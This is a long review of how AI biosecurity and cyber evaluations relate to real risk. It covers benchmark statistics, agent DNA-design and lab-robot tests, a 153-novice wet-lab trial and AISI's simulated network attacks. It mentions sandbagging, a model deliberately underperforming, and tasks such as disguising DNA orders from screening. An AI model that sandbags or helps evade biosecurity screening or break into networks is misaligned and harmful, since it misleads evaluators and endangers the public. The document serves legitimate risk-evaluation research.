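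Testers can use such estimates to shorten a test. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used results from 192 models to analyze eight benchmarks of how safely models behave. For several of the benchmarks, about ten questions, each chosen based on the previous answers, were enough to estimate the full score closely, which cut the cost of testing by 97% to 99%. The method can also detect crude sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could.

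The analysis can also show that one score mixes several traits. Ai2, an AI research institute, examined a benchmark that combines harmful requests with harmless ones that look suspicious. Performance on the harmful requests correlated mostly with safety, and performance on the harmless ones mostly with general reasoning. A biology benchmark could have a similar problem if some of its questions require real laboratory knowledge and others can be answered through clever reasoning.

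Ellison, Lee and colleagues at RAND, an American policy institute, applied the method to biological danger in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (2026). They found that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between leading models, but a group of harder tasks still does, and recent gains are concentrated there. An average over all tasks can hide these gains. If models already solve 80 of 100 tasks, and a new model solves 10 of the other 20 where its predecessor solved 5, the total rises only from 85 to 90, although the number of hard tasks solved has doubled.

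Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* had also described rapid saturation among the publicly documented biology benchmarks, including those that try to capture practical laboratory skill. The best models still miss about four in ten VCT questions, so the test can still show whether a new model is better than the last. But it can show little more about how models compare with human experts, since models now outscore all of them.

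Item response theory can't show whether a question is relevant to danger, since even a question about medieval poetry could separate models very well. Ellison and colleagues describe the difficult tasks as "theorized" to be relevant to real-world risks, so the tasks' relevance rests on expert judgment.

### Designs and programs that a laboratory can try

An agent's output can be checked more directly than a quiz answer. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three tasks from a possible route to a hazardous DNA sequence: designing DNA fragments that fit together, disguising an order from the screening that DNA companies use, and programming a laboratory robot that joins DNA. The agents had programming tools and, for some tasks, web search. Software scored their output.

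Eight models took part. The human baseline came from 175 hours of work by experts who had a doctorate or equivalent experience and knew how to program. They had up to five hours per task. The experts averaged 20% on the robot task, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100% in every run. Every model beat the median expert on the tasks it did not refuse. The disguise task was the hardest for the models, perhaps because no published method exists for it. Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 78% on it, compared with 22% for the experts, but three models refused it every time.

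The human scores probably understate what experts can do. Liu and colleagues turned each task into a programming problem, whereas a biologist designing DNA fragments would normally use a dedicated design program or work by hand. Some experts lost points through coding mistakes. The comparison shows that agents are very good at biology tasks in this form, but it is weaker evidence of who would do better at the same work in an ordinary laboratory.

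Liu and colleagues then tried the robot code on a real machine. They used o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model from 2025, with a commercial kit and harmless DNA. A person photographed the equipment, told the model where the materials were, and ran the program it wrote. When the robot's software rejected the program, the person gave the model the exact error message, and the model corrected its code. The robot assembled the DNA in all three attempts, and sequencing confirmed the result.

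The model did better on the physical robot than in simulation. In the simulation it could have checked its own program but didn't always do so, while in the laboratory someone kept running the code until it worked. So the simulation underestimated the model's ability, and a modest amount of unskilled help can account for the difference. However, there were only three successes, and a method that worked just 37% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding three times in a row. The test also covered only one routine step, and a person did everything else.

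*Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (Brady and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check by RAND on DNA design. Eight models had to design sequences for a harmless fluorescent protein and for one segment of an influenza virus, working through a simulated interface for a machine that makes DNA. The older models kept making the same small mistake, which would have ruined the product in a laboratory. The three newest, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, reliably met every criterion, including an expert's review. The researchers also made and assembled a fluorescent-protein design by an agent running on o3, with only slight changes to the agent's laboratory instructions, and bacteria carrying it glowed green.

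A few lines of code would have fixed the older models' mistake. End-to-end scoring made those models look far from success when they were close to it, and a user who spotted the error could have corrected it. Several models refused every request that involved influenza. The researchers had not seriously tried to get around those refusals, and they caution against treating them as strong protection.

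Another RAND study, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), compared models' knowledge of biological tools with their ability to use them. Seven models first answered questions about which specialized program suits a given function, such as designing a protein, and many scored about 80%. Every model did worse when the question instead described a realistic project and left the model to work out which function it needed. Refusals don't fully explain the drop. The agents then had to operate two such programs, one for predicting how viral proteins might escape immunity and one for designing proteins. They could often do this, but most were inconsistent. Failures often came from mishandled data or trouble working unaided, and less from ignorance of biology. Giving the agents more biological detail didn't reliably help.

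In that small comparison between a proxy indicator and something closer to a direct task sample, the proxy gave too optimistic a result. In the robot trial by Liu and colleagues, the error was in the opposite direction.

### From scores to risk

When models did worse than experts on virology questions, their scores offered some reassurance, because a model that couldn't diagnose a failed experiment on paper was unlikely to guide a beginner through an experiment. Leading models now outscore every expert who has taken VCT, so a developer who wants to show that a model is safe can no longer cite low scores and has to rely on some other obstacle, such as safeguards or the difficulty of laboratory work. The question sets and agent tasks show that current models have expert-level knowledge of much practical biology, that novices can draw on part of it, and that some of the designs and programs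 physically work.

Those scores are still far from an estimate of risk, which would also need to include how many people might try to cause harm, what materials and skills they have, whether anyone would stop them, and how much damage a success would do. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefense, devotes much of the review *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) to what these evaluations measure and how their scores connect to real-world harm.

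How much AI helps a novice depends heavily on whether it helps with the remaining steps. If a project has five independent steps and a novice has a 20% chance of completing each, the novice will finish about 0.03% of the time. If AI guaranteed success at one step but didn't help with the others, that chance would rise fivefold but stay below 0.2%. If AI instead raised the chance at every step to 60%, the novice would finish almost 8% of the time. A high VCT score is consistent with either case, because the test mostly covers one kind of step.

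Newer tests try to cover more of the process. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes at length from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which includes a simulated laboratory project that would take several weeks in reality. The model had to design an experiment with harmless organisms, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without further guidance. In a separate exercise, two experts in pandemic science found the model weak at devising new biological threats, a kind of creativity that question sets barely test. The simulated project is much closer to a direct task sample than a quiz is, but it assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, which few novices would have. OpenAI also had not yet decided how good a result would have to be to indicate a concerning degree of uplift.

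## The 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices

By mid-2025, leading language models were outscoring most virologists on questions about failed experiments, but nobody had tested on a large scale whether they could help a beginner carry out an experiment. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran such a test that summer in Cambridge, Massachusetts. For eight weeks, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience attempted harmless tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use AI and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. The AI group did no better on the main measure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the trial in full, and Active Site summarizes it in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

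### Eight weeks in the laboratory

The volunteers had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject, so they were better prepared than the average member of the public. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to the AI group and 76 to the internet group.

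Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours) to work on five tasks. Three of them (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) made up the core sequence, and the main measure was the share of participants who completed all three. The other two were a warm-up in handling small volumes of liquid and an exercise in measuring RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, work out which equipment it needed and pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

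The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. For most of the trial, they had models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, since GPT-5 arrived only two weeks before the end. The laboratory blocked AI tools for the internet group, and it blocked email and messaging for everyone so that nobody could ask a human expert. Four people in the internet group later admitted to using AI occasionally, but leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

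Participants knew whether they had access to AI, but the scientists who scored their work did not, because two couriers with no part in the scoring collected the samples and mixed the groups together. The researchers registered the main measure before the trial began and fixed their analysis plan before they learned who had been in which group. After the trial, but still before unblinding, they lowered the passing mark for virus production because the small quantities they had supplied made the original mark unreasonable.

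The trial tested the skills an attacker would need much more directly than any quiz, but it left out a lot. For safety, the researchers chose tasks that didn't use one another's products. They also supplied a working laboratory, which a real attacker would have to set up. The trial therefore measured whether novices could do several parts of such a project, not whether they could organize and finish one.

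### Completion rates

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

In the last row, only five of the 76 people in the internet group and four of the 77 in the AI group succeeded. Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher success rate.

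Cell culture gave the clearest sign of a benefit. If AI made no difference, a gap that large in its favor would appear about 6% of the time, slightly above the conventional 5% threshold. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it, a gap that does meet the threshold. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. But the trial tested each task separately without adjusting for the number of tests, so one favorable result among several is weaker evidence than it would be alone.

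The researchers also divided the tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. A larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed every step except the final step of cloning. A statistical model estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. This is stronger evidence than the task completion rates alone, but weaker than a lead on 21 of 22 steps might suggest, because a group that gets ahead at an early step tends to stay ahead at later ones.

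Success was also concentrated in a few people. Participants had to pass cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so if success at cloning had been unrelated to success at the other two tasks, only about 2% of the internet group (0.12 × 0.18) would have completed all three core tasks. In fact, 6.6% did. A simple risk estimate that multiplied the success rates of separate steps would have badly underestimated how many novices could complete them all. General ability may explain some of the difference, since people in the internet group who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture.

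### What the intervals rule out

The AI group completed the core sequence at 0.79 times the rate of the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Since 6.6% of the internet group completed it, that interval corresponds to a completion rate with AI of anywhere from under 2% to about 17%. A standard calculation from the same counts puts the difference between the groups anywhere from 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better.

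The trial therefore rules out the effect that its designers had planned for. Based on pilot work, they had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, and they chose the number of participants to detect this gain of almost 22 points. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial became much less sensitive. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial like this would have found a significant difference only about 36% of the time. It would have needed more than 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that effect.

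To get more out of the data, the researchers combined all five tasks in one Bayesian model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and personal skill. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) If 15% of novices would manage such a task without AI, the estimate implies that 21% would with it, and the limits imply 11% and 39%. For the core sequence as a whole, the estimate is 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35.

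Under the model, the probability that AI helps on a typical task is about 86%. The model uses data from tasks that many people completed to inform its estimates for those that few did. This is sensible, but the analysis is exploratory because the researchers turned to it after seeing how few people had finished the core sequence. The results suggest that a threefold improvement for the average novice is unlikely, at least with mid-2025 AI models and eight weeks to work, but a doubling or no effect remains possible. The researchers warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

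### Forecasts before and after

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the trial's outcome before anyone knew it. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median predictions for the core sequence in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects.

| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
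|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts fell between the other two groups. The virologists did worst, perhaps because people with years of laboratory experience forget how hard the work was at first. But there were only 17 virologists, so the difference from the other groups could be noise.

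The forecasters clearly underestimated how hard the work would be for novices, which accounts for most of their error. They predicted a 27% success rate in the AI group, but the observed rate was 5.2%, with a 95% interval reaching only about 13%. The evidence that they were wrong about AI's relative contribution is weaker. Their 27% forecast was 2.25 times their 12% forecast for the control group, and the trial's results don't rule out an improvement of that proportion. The virologists, who overestimated the success rates most, expected AI to raise them by only a third, which happens to match the Bayesian estimate.

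Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. After learning the trial's result, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial's result most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

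A surprising result thus moved opinion only slightly. That seems reasonable, since novice skill is only one part of the risk and the models were about to be replaced. Forecasters also judged that if 25% of novices succeeded with AI in a later trial and 5% without it, a fivefold improvement, the risk would be 0.7%, a little more than double. But these small probabilities are imprecise. In the first survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold spread, so a change of a tenth of a percentage point in the median is better evidence of which way opinion moved than of the true risk.

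### Wrong advice in the cloning task

The researchers had expected AI to help most with cloning. Their pilot work suggested that 58.5% of people would succeed without AI and 85.5% with it. In the trial, cloning was the only task on which the AI group did slightly worse, and few people in either group succeeded at it.

Poor laboratory skills seemed the obvious explanation for the failures. Before starting the bench work, participants had to choose the right materials and a suitable method, which they could do entirely on a computer. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 finished the task, so on those figures 44 people knew what to use and then failed in the laboratory.

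In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), researchers at SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They found that many of the 56 had requested several sets of materials, only some of them right, and had then used the wrong ones. So they counted what each person had actually used in the last attempt. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, 33 used the right ones, 29 of those also used the right method, and 12 succeeded.

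The original count was 12 successes among 56 people with the right materials, or 21%, while the new count is 12 among 29 people with a workable plan, or 41%. More than half of those who requested materials had chosen a plan that could not work. The transcripts show that the models had often given them wrong advice, and the original paper notes that the models often suggested incorrect materials. Some of the failures were therefore due to the models' advice rather than the novices' lab skills.

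How large a part is uncertain, because the 29 who got the plan right may also have been more capable in the laboratory, and the others might have done worse than 41% even with good advice. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore treat 41% as an upper limit. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 of the 77 would have finished, or 32%, against 18% in the internet group. That is a rough ceiling on what better advice could have achieved, but it would have been very different from the result the trial reported.

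The recount also changes what the trial implies about proxies. In 2025, a model that beat virologists at troubleshooting questions still often got a purely computational choice wrong. The benchmark questions supply the relevant facts, which novices often left out of their own questions. A proxy made of novices' questions about the choices they faced might have predicted the failure without a laboratory. Some of the gap between benchmark scores and laboratory results therefore came from testing the wrong questions, and a better set of questions could close that part.

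Rodriguez and colleagues also compared the models of 2025 with those of 2026. The newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that had caused participants to fail the task, and they are much less sensitive to badly written questions. This suggests that a new trial would find more uplift. But the comparison scores advice, so it is also a proxy, and nobody tested the improved advice in a laboratory. The newest models are also not reliable at every kind of laboratory decision. In *LabBench*, a company's benchmark unrelated to the older LAB-Bench, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) report results on 20 decisions from real drug-discovery and genomics projects, where the best agents met only about 41% of the criteria for choosing the next experiment.

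### Hand skills and tacit knowledge

Wrong advice can't explain all the failures. Of the 29 people with a workable plan for cloning, 17 still failed at it. Fewer than one in five participants completed virus production, even though the researchers supplied what they needed from the earlier step, so cloning errors did not hold anyone back.

The trial gives mixed support to the long-standing view that tacit knowledge protects the public from untrained attackers. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, although it requires clean technique and the ability to tell whether cells are healthy, skills that biologists traditionally learn from a mentor. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Participants apparently learned some of the physical skills by watching others, and AI has less to add where a free video already teaches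 a skill.

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the idea of a single barrier is misleading. They rank laboratory skills by how long each takes to learn. Manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without it. Following a procedure in order and recognizing common failures take weeks to months. Adapting a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing undocumented failures takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, so inexperience does little to prevent misuse.

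Jia and colleagues argue that beginners can learn the basics, citing the 131,500 biology degrees that US institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter a yearly competition in engineering organisms. Most of those people had teachers and equipment, so the numbers are better evidence that the skills are common than of how quickly someone could learn them alone. The trial addresses that question more directly, but its 156 hours are only about four weeks of full-time work, at the short end of the times Jia and colleagues give. Its low completion rates are consistent with both their view and the one they criticize. A six-month trial would distinguish the two better, because many more people should succeed by the end if Jia and colleagues are right.

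### How well the novices used AI

The participants may also not have used the models as effectively as they could have. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but some barely used AI, and 40% never uploaded a photograph, which might have helped when asking about unfamiliar equipment or an odd-looking result. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), points out that such a trial measures the combination of a model's ability and its users' skill in drawing on it. It may take months for people to learn to use a model well and for outsiders to build tools that make it more useful.

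In the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, models alone also often scored better than novices using them. In the laboratory trial, neither heavier users nor those who uploaded more images were detectably more successful at cell culture. That is only weak evidence against this explanation, because people who are stuck tend to ask more questions, which could hide a real benefit.

It is also hard to tell whether a failure came from a novice's bad question or the model's wrong answer. A 2025 model that gave a novice the wrong materials might have given an expert the right ones, because the expert would have supplied the missing facts and noticed an implausible reply. The novices seem to have noticed that something was wrong. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group's belief that AI was helping declined, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped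 them.

For judging danger, how quickly the user and the model can each change matters more than the distinction between them. Hand skills take months of practice to improve, but a novice can switch to a better model in a minute. If a newer model also handles vague questions better, the novice benefits without learning anything about prompting. This makes the cloning results the least reassuring part of the trial, even though AI seemed to help least with cloning.

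### The Los Alamos pilot

A smaller study had a contrasting result. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research center, ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted a three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five could use only the internet. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports that three of the five with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Most of the difference arose on the second day, when three of five people passed with AI and one of four passed without it.

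With groups that small, chance would produce a gap at least as large about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five in the AI group had succeeded. The paper reports three of five for the internet group, but its description of who succeeded accounts for only two. Staff also gave hints to anyone who was stuck, so the success rates don't show what people could do unaided. The pilot's results are consistent with AI giving a large benefit, a small one or none, so they don't contradict the larger trial.

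What the observers saw was more useful than a score of successes and failures, which would not have shown the problems volunteers had with the model. In an earlier version of the setup, volunteers could talk to ChatGPT and show it video, but it kept telling them to press a red button on machines that had none. Switching to o1 and text seemed to solve this, although some people complained that the long answers slowed them down.

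Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should give up on statistical significance, because people vary too much and groups will always be too small, and should instead describe in detail how AI helps or misleads its users. They would also divide a procedure into segments that everyone can attempt, including those who failed the previous one. The later trial supports the advice to describe AI's effects in detail, since the notebooks and transcripts explained the cloning result far better than the completion rates did. It does not support giving up on statistical significance. Without random assignment and a reasonably large comparison group, researchers could easily have credited AI with all of the AI group's success at cell culture, when more than half of the internet group also succeeded.

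Romero-Severson and colleagues want a test procedure that almost nobody can complete without AI, because otherwise there is little room for AI to improve results. The core sequence in the larger trial met that condition, but almost nobody completed it with AI either. Active Site notes that differences were easier to detect on tasks with success rates nearer to 50%. Such tasks are less like the whole project, however, so to get a clear answer a tester has to either accept less realism or pay for many more participants.

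### Novices and experts

Some critics object that novices are the wrong people to study. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees when it tried to make biological weapons, and US investigators concluded that a government biodefense researcher carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001. Someone with partial training who lacks one piece of knowledge can recognize a bad answer and gain a great deal from a correct one, so such people should benefit from a better model before novices do. If so, a company that waits for a trial with novices to show uplift will be warned too late.

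The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would try to cause mass death if they could. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among the 200,000 people with biology doctorates. With these invented figures, an expert would have to be about 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to pose the same danger. That ratio isn't absurd for a project at which nearly every novice would fail. The calculation assumes that malice is equally common in both groups, and nobody knows whether it is.

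The objection is right that a negative result among novices can't rule out danger from people with some training, since AI that barely helps novices may still help a struggling graduate student a great deal. But a large effect among novices would be alarming whatever the effect on experts. The trial offers almost no evidence about how experience changes the help AI gives, because everyone taking part was a beginner. Among these beginners, prior knowledge of biology made no detectable difference to how much AI helped with cell culture.

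Trials with experts would be harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and they differ so much from one another that small groups may not be comparable. Each person could instead work both with and without AI, as Zhang and colleagues had people do for their shorter questions. This works for tasks that take a few days but less well for tasks that take several months, because people learn from the first task. Success is also harder to define for original research than for an established procedure, as METR observes, and experts might want the most help with original research.

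### Prospects for a repeat

Active Site has said it intends to repeat the trial as models improve, but nobody had published a repeat with newer models by early December 2026. The most direct evidence about novices doing laboratory work is therefore more than a year old and concerns models that their developers have since replaced several times.

After seeing the 2025 result, forecasters predicted that 7% of an AI group would complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. These predictions may be too low. Parry and colleagues note that benchmark scores have tended to rise faster than forecasters expect, and the forecasters answered before Rodriguez and colleagues had shown how many people failed at cloning because of a choice that newer models handle better. Virus production would still limit how many people finish, because the sequence requires it and the AI group's success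 rate at that step was 18%.

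## Hacking puzzles and simulated company networks

Hacking is easier to sample than laboratory work. Testers can build a simulated company network, called a cyber range, let a model attack it without harming anyone, and reset it between attempts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models before and after release, has given many of the same models both capture-the-flag puzzles and cyber ranges. Comparing the two sets of results shows how well a model's puzzle scores predict its success on a simulated network.

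### Isolated skills and whole attacks

Each of AISI's puzzles tests a particular skill, such as working out what a program does, in a self-contained setup. The suite has about 95 puzzles at four levels of difficulty. The easiest suit someone with technical training but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst, and the hardest, expert-level puzzles usually call for a specialist with at least ten years of experience. Few puzzles are at the expert level. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses a subset of 70 puzzles that includes eight of them, so solving one more in every attempt would raise a model's score at that level by 12.5 percentage points.

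A simulated company network requires a model to work out much more on its own than a hacking puzzle does. Given a goal, the model has to explore machines that may be irrelevant, decide which are worth attacking, and use what it gains on one to reach the next. Something it learns early may become useful only hours later. Many of its attempts will fail, and it has to notice this and change its approach without help.

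AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model has to steal data from a protected database, which takes 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial control system in seven steps. In both ranges, the model starts with access to the network, AISI has planted a series of weaknesses that lead to the goal, and nobody defends the machines.

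### Seven models, August 2024 to February 2026

In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models on the two ranges. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed an average of 9.8. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and none got past the third.

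The best single run on The Last Ones completed 22 of 32 steps (69%). But those steps made up only about 6 of the 14 hours (43%) that AISI then estimated an expert would need for the whole attack. The remaining steps take longer on average, so a step count can make a model look closer to finishing than it is.

Models also got further when AISI let them run longer. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased progress by up to 59%. The relationship was roughly log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in tokens $T$ added about the same number of steps:

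$$\text{steps} \approx a + b \log_{10} T$$

Opus 4.6 averaged about 16 steps with 100 million tokens, so its $b$ is about 6, and each doubling of the budget added nearly two steps. If the line continued, an average of 32 steps would take almost 40 billion tokens. At AISI's figure of roughly $85 for a 100-million-token run, that would cost more than $30,000. AISI did not test beyond 100 million tokens, so it is unknown whether the line continues that far. Up to 100 million tokens, an attacker needs no technical skill to benefit from a larger budget, only the money to keep the model running.

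The token budget also complicates comparisons between puzzles and ranges. AISI limits many of its puzzle runs to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare results across years, and it acknowledges that this understates what models can do. The limit holds back newer models more, because they make better use of extra tokens. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* describes AISI's chart for The Last Ones, in which older models such as GPT-4o level off early, while the newest climb steeply after the first million tokens. Stopping every run at a million tokens would have hidden much of the difference between them.

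### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes "continued improvement" on puzzles but "significant improvement" on simulated attacks. No model had completed an expert-level puzzle before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them. It was also the first model to finish the simulated attack The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

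Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computing part of the range, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model. The newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. A test result therefore applies to one version of a model, and a developer can change the model substantially without renaming it.

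OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on the puzzles. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives expert-level scores of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts by AISI's first count and 3 by its later count.

Ten attempts are too few to rank models this close together. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and two equally good models would differ by as much as 6 successes to 3 more than a third of the time. So neither the later Mythos Preview's lead on the simulated network nor GPT-5.5's three-point lead on puzzles establishes which model was better. Average step counts use more of the information in each run, so the rise from 16 steps to 22 is better evidence of a jump than the three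 completions alone.

The puzzle results do show this jump when AISI summarizes them another way. AISI timed or estimated how long experts need for each puzzle, then calculated the length of puzzle that a model solves 80% of the time. That length was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It had doubled about every 4.7 months since late 2024, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out well above the trend. How far above is unclear because the suite had too few puzzles hard enough to test them. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and even under the 2.5-million-token limit, Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time.

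### Models with uneven results

Puzzle scores were more misleading for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026 AISI reported that GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, roughly matched Opus 4.6 on puzzles at all four difficulty levels. On The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 only up to step 11, then stalled and finished about level with the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on puzzles but did worse than Sonnet 4.5 on the range. GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by an estimated four months based on puzzles, but by nearly seven based on the range.

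AISI considers the range comparison weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than puzzles. It also can't tell from step counts whether a stalled model lacked the skill for one particular step or couldn't keep a long plan going. A puzzle that isolated the skill needed at step 12 could help separate these explanations, so a proxy remains useful for diagnosis even when it predicts poorly.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, showed the opposite pattern. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it on both The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a benchmark built on 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing, on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading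 models did so on an average of 20. Kimi K3 still finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts.

A tester who ruled out a network takeover based on that zero would have been wrong, because an attacker can evidently break into a weakly defended network without being able to hack one of the world's most closely examined browsers.

### Zero Energy

On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from a harder range, which took it five months to design, build and secure. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route. The lack of a planted route makes the test a better sample of a real attack.

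The range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, and the model's goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, failed every time, though AISI notes that more time, more tokens or different prompting might have changed that. The two Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, who had expected the range to "hold for a lot longer."

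The fastest run took the five hours in that headline and cost about $50. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models always succeeded, so only time and cost indicate that the newer one is better. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) corrects a claim in some news coverage that the model did in five hours what took people five months. The five months were spent building the network, and nobody has reported how long human attackers would need to break into it.

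Irregular, a company that tests models for hacking ability, evaluated two of these models. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 of the company's self-contained challenges at least once. The stronger GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22, according to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. On longer scenarios, which require a model to plan an attack and recover from setbacks, GPT-5.6 Sol had an average success rate of 27%, compared with 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

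### What the puzzle scores predicted

The table sets isolated tests beside simulated networks for the models that have taken both.

| Model | Isolated tests | Simulated network |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% on AISI's expert puzzles | The Last Ones: never finished, at most 16 steps on average |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% on the same puzzles | The Last Ones: finished 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 68.6% on the same puzzles | The Last Ones: finished 3 of 10, 22 steps on average |
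| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Solved AISI's six longest puzzles every time | The Last Ones: finished 6 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About level with GLM-5.2 on AISI's puzzles | The Last Ones: 16 steps on average |
| GLM-5.2 | About level with Opus 4.6; 24% on ExploitBench | The Last Ones: 11 steps on average |
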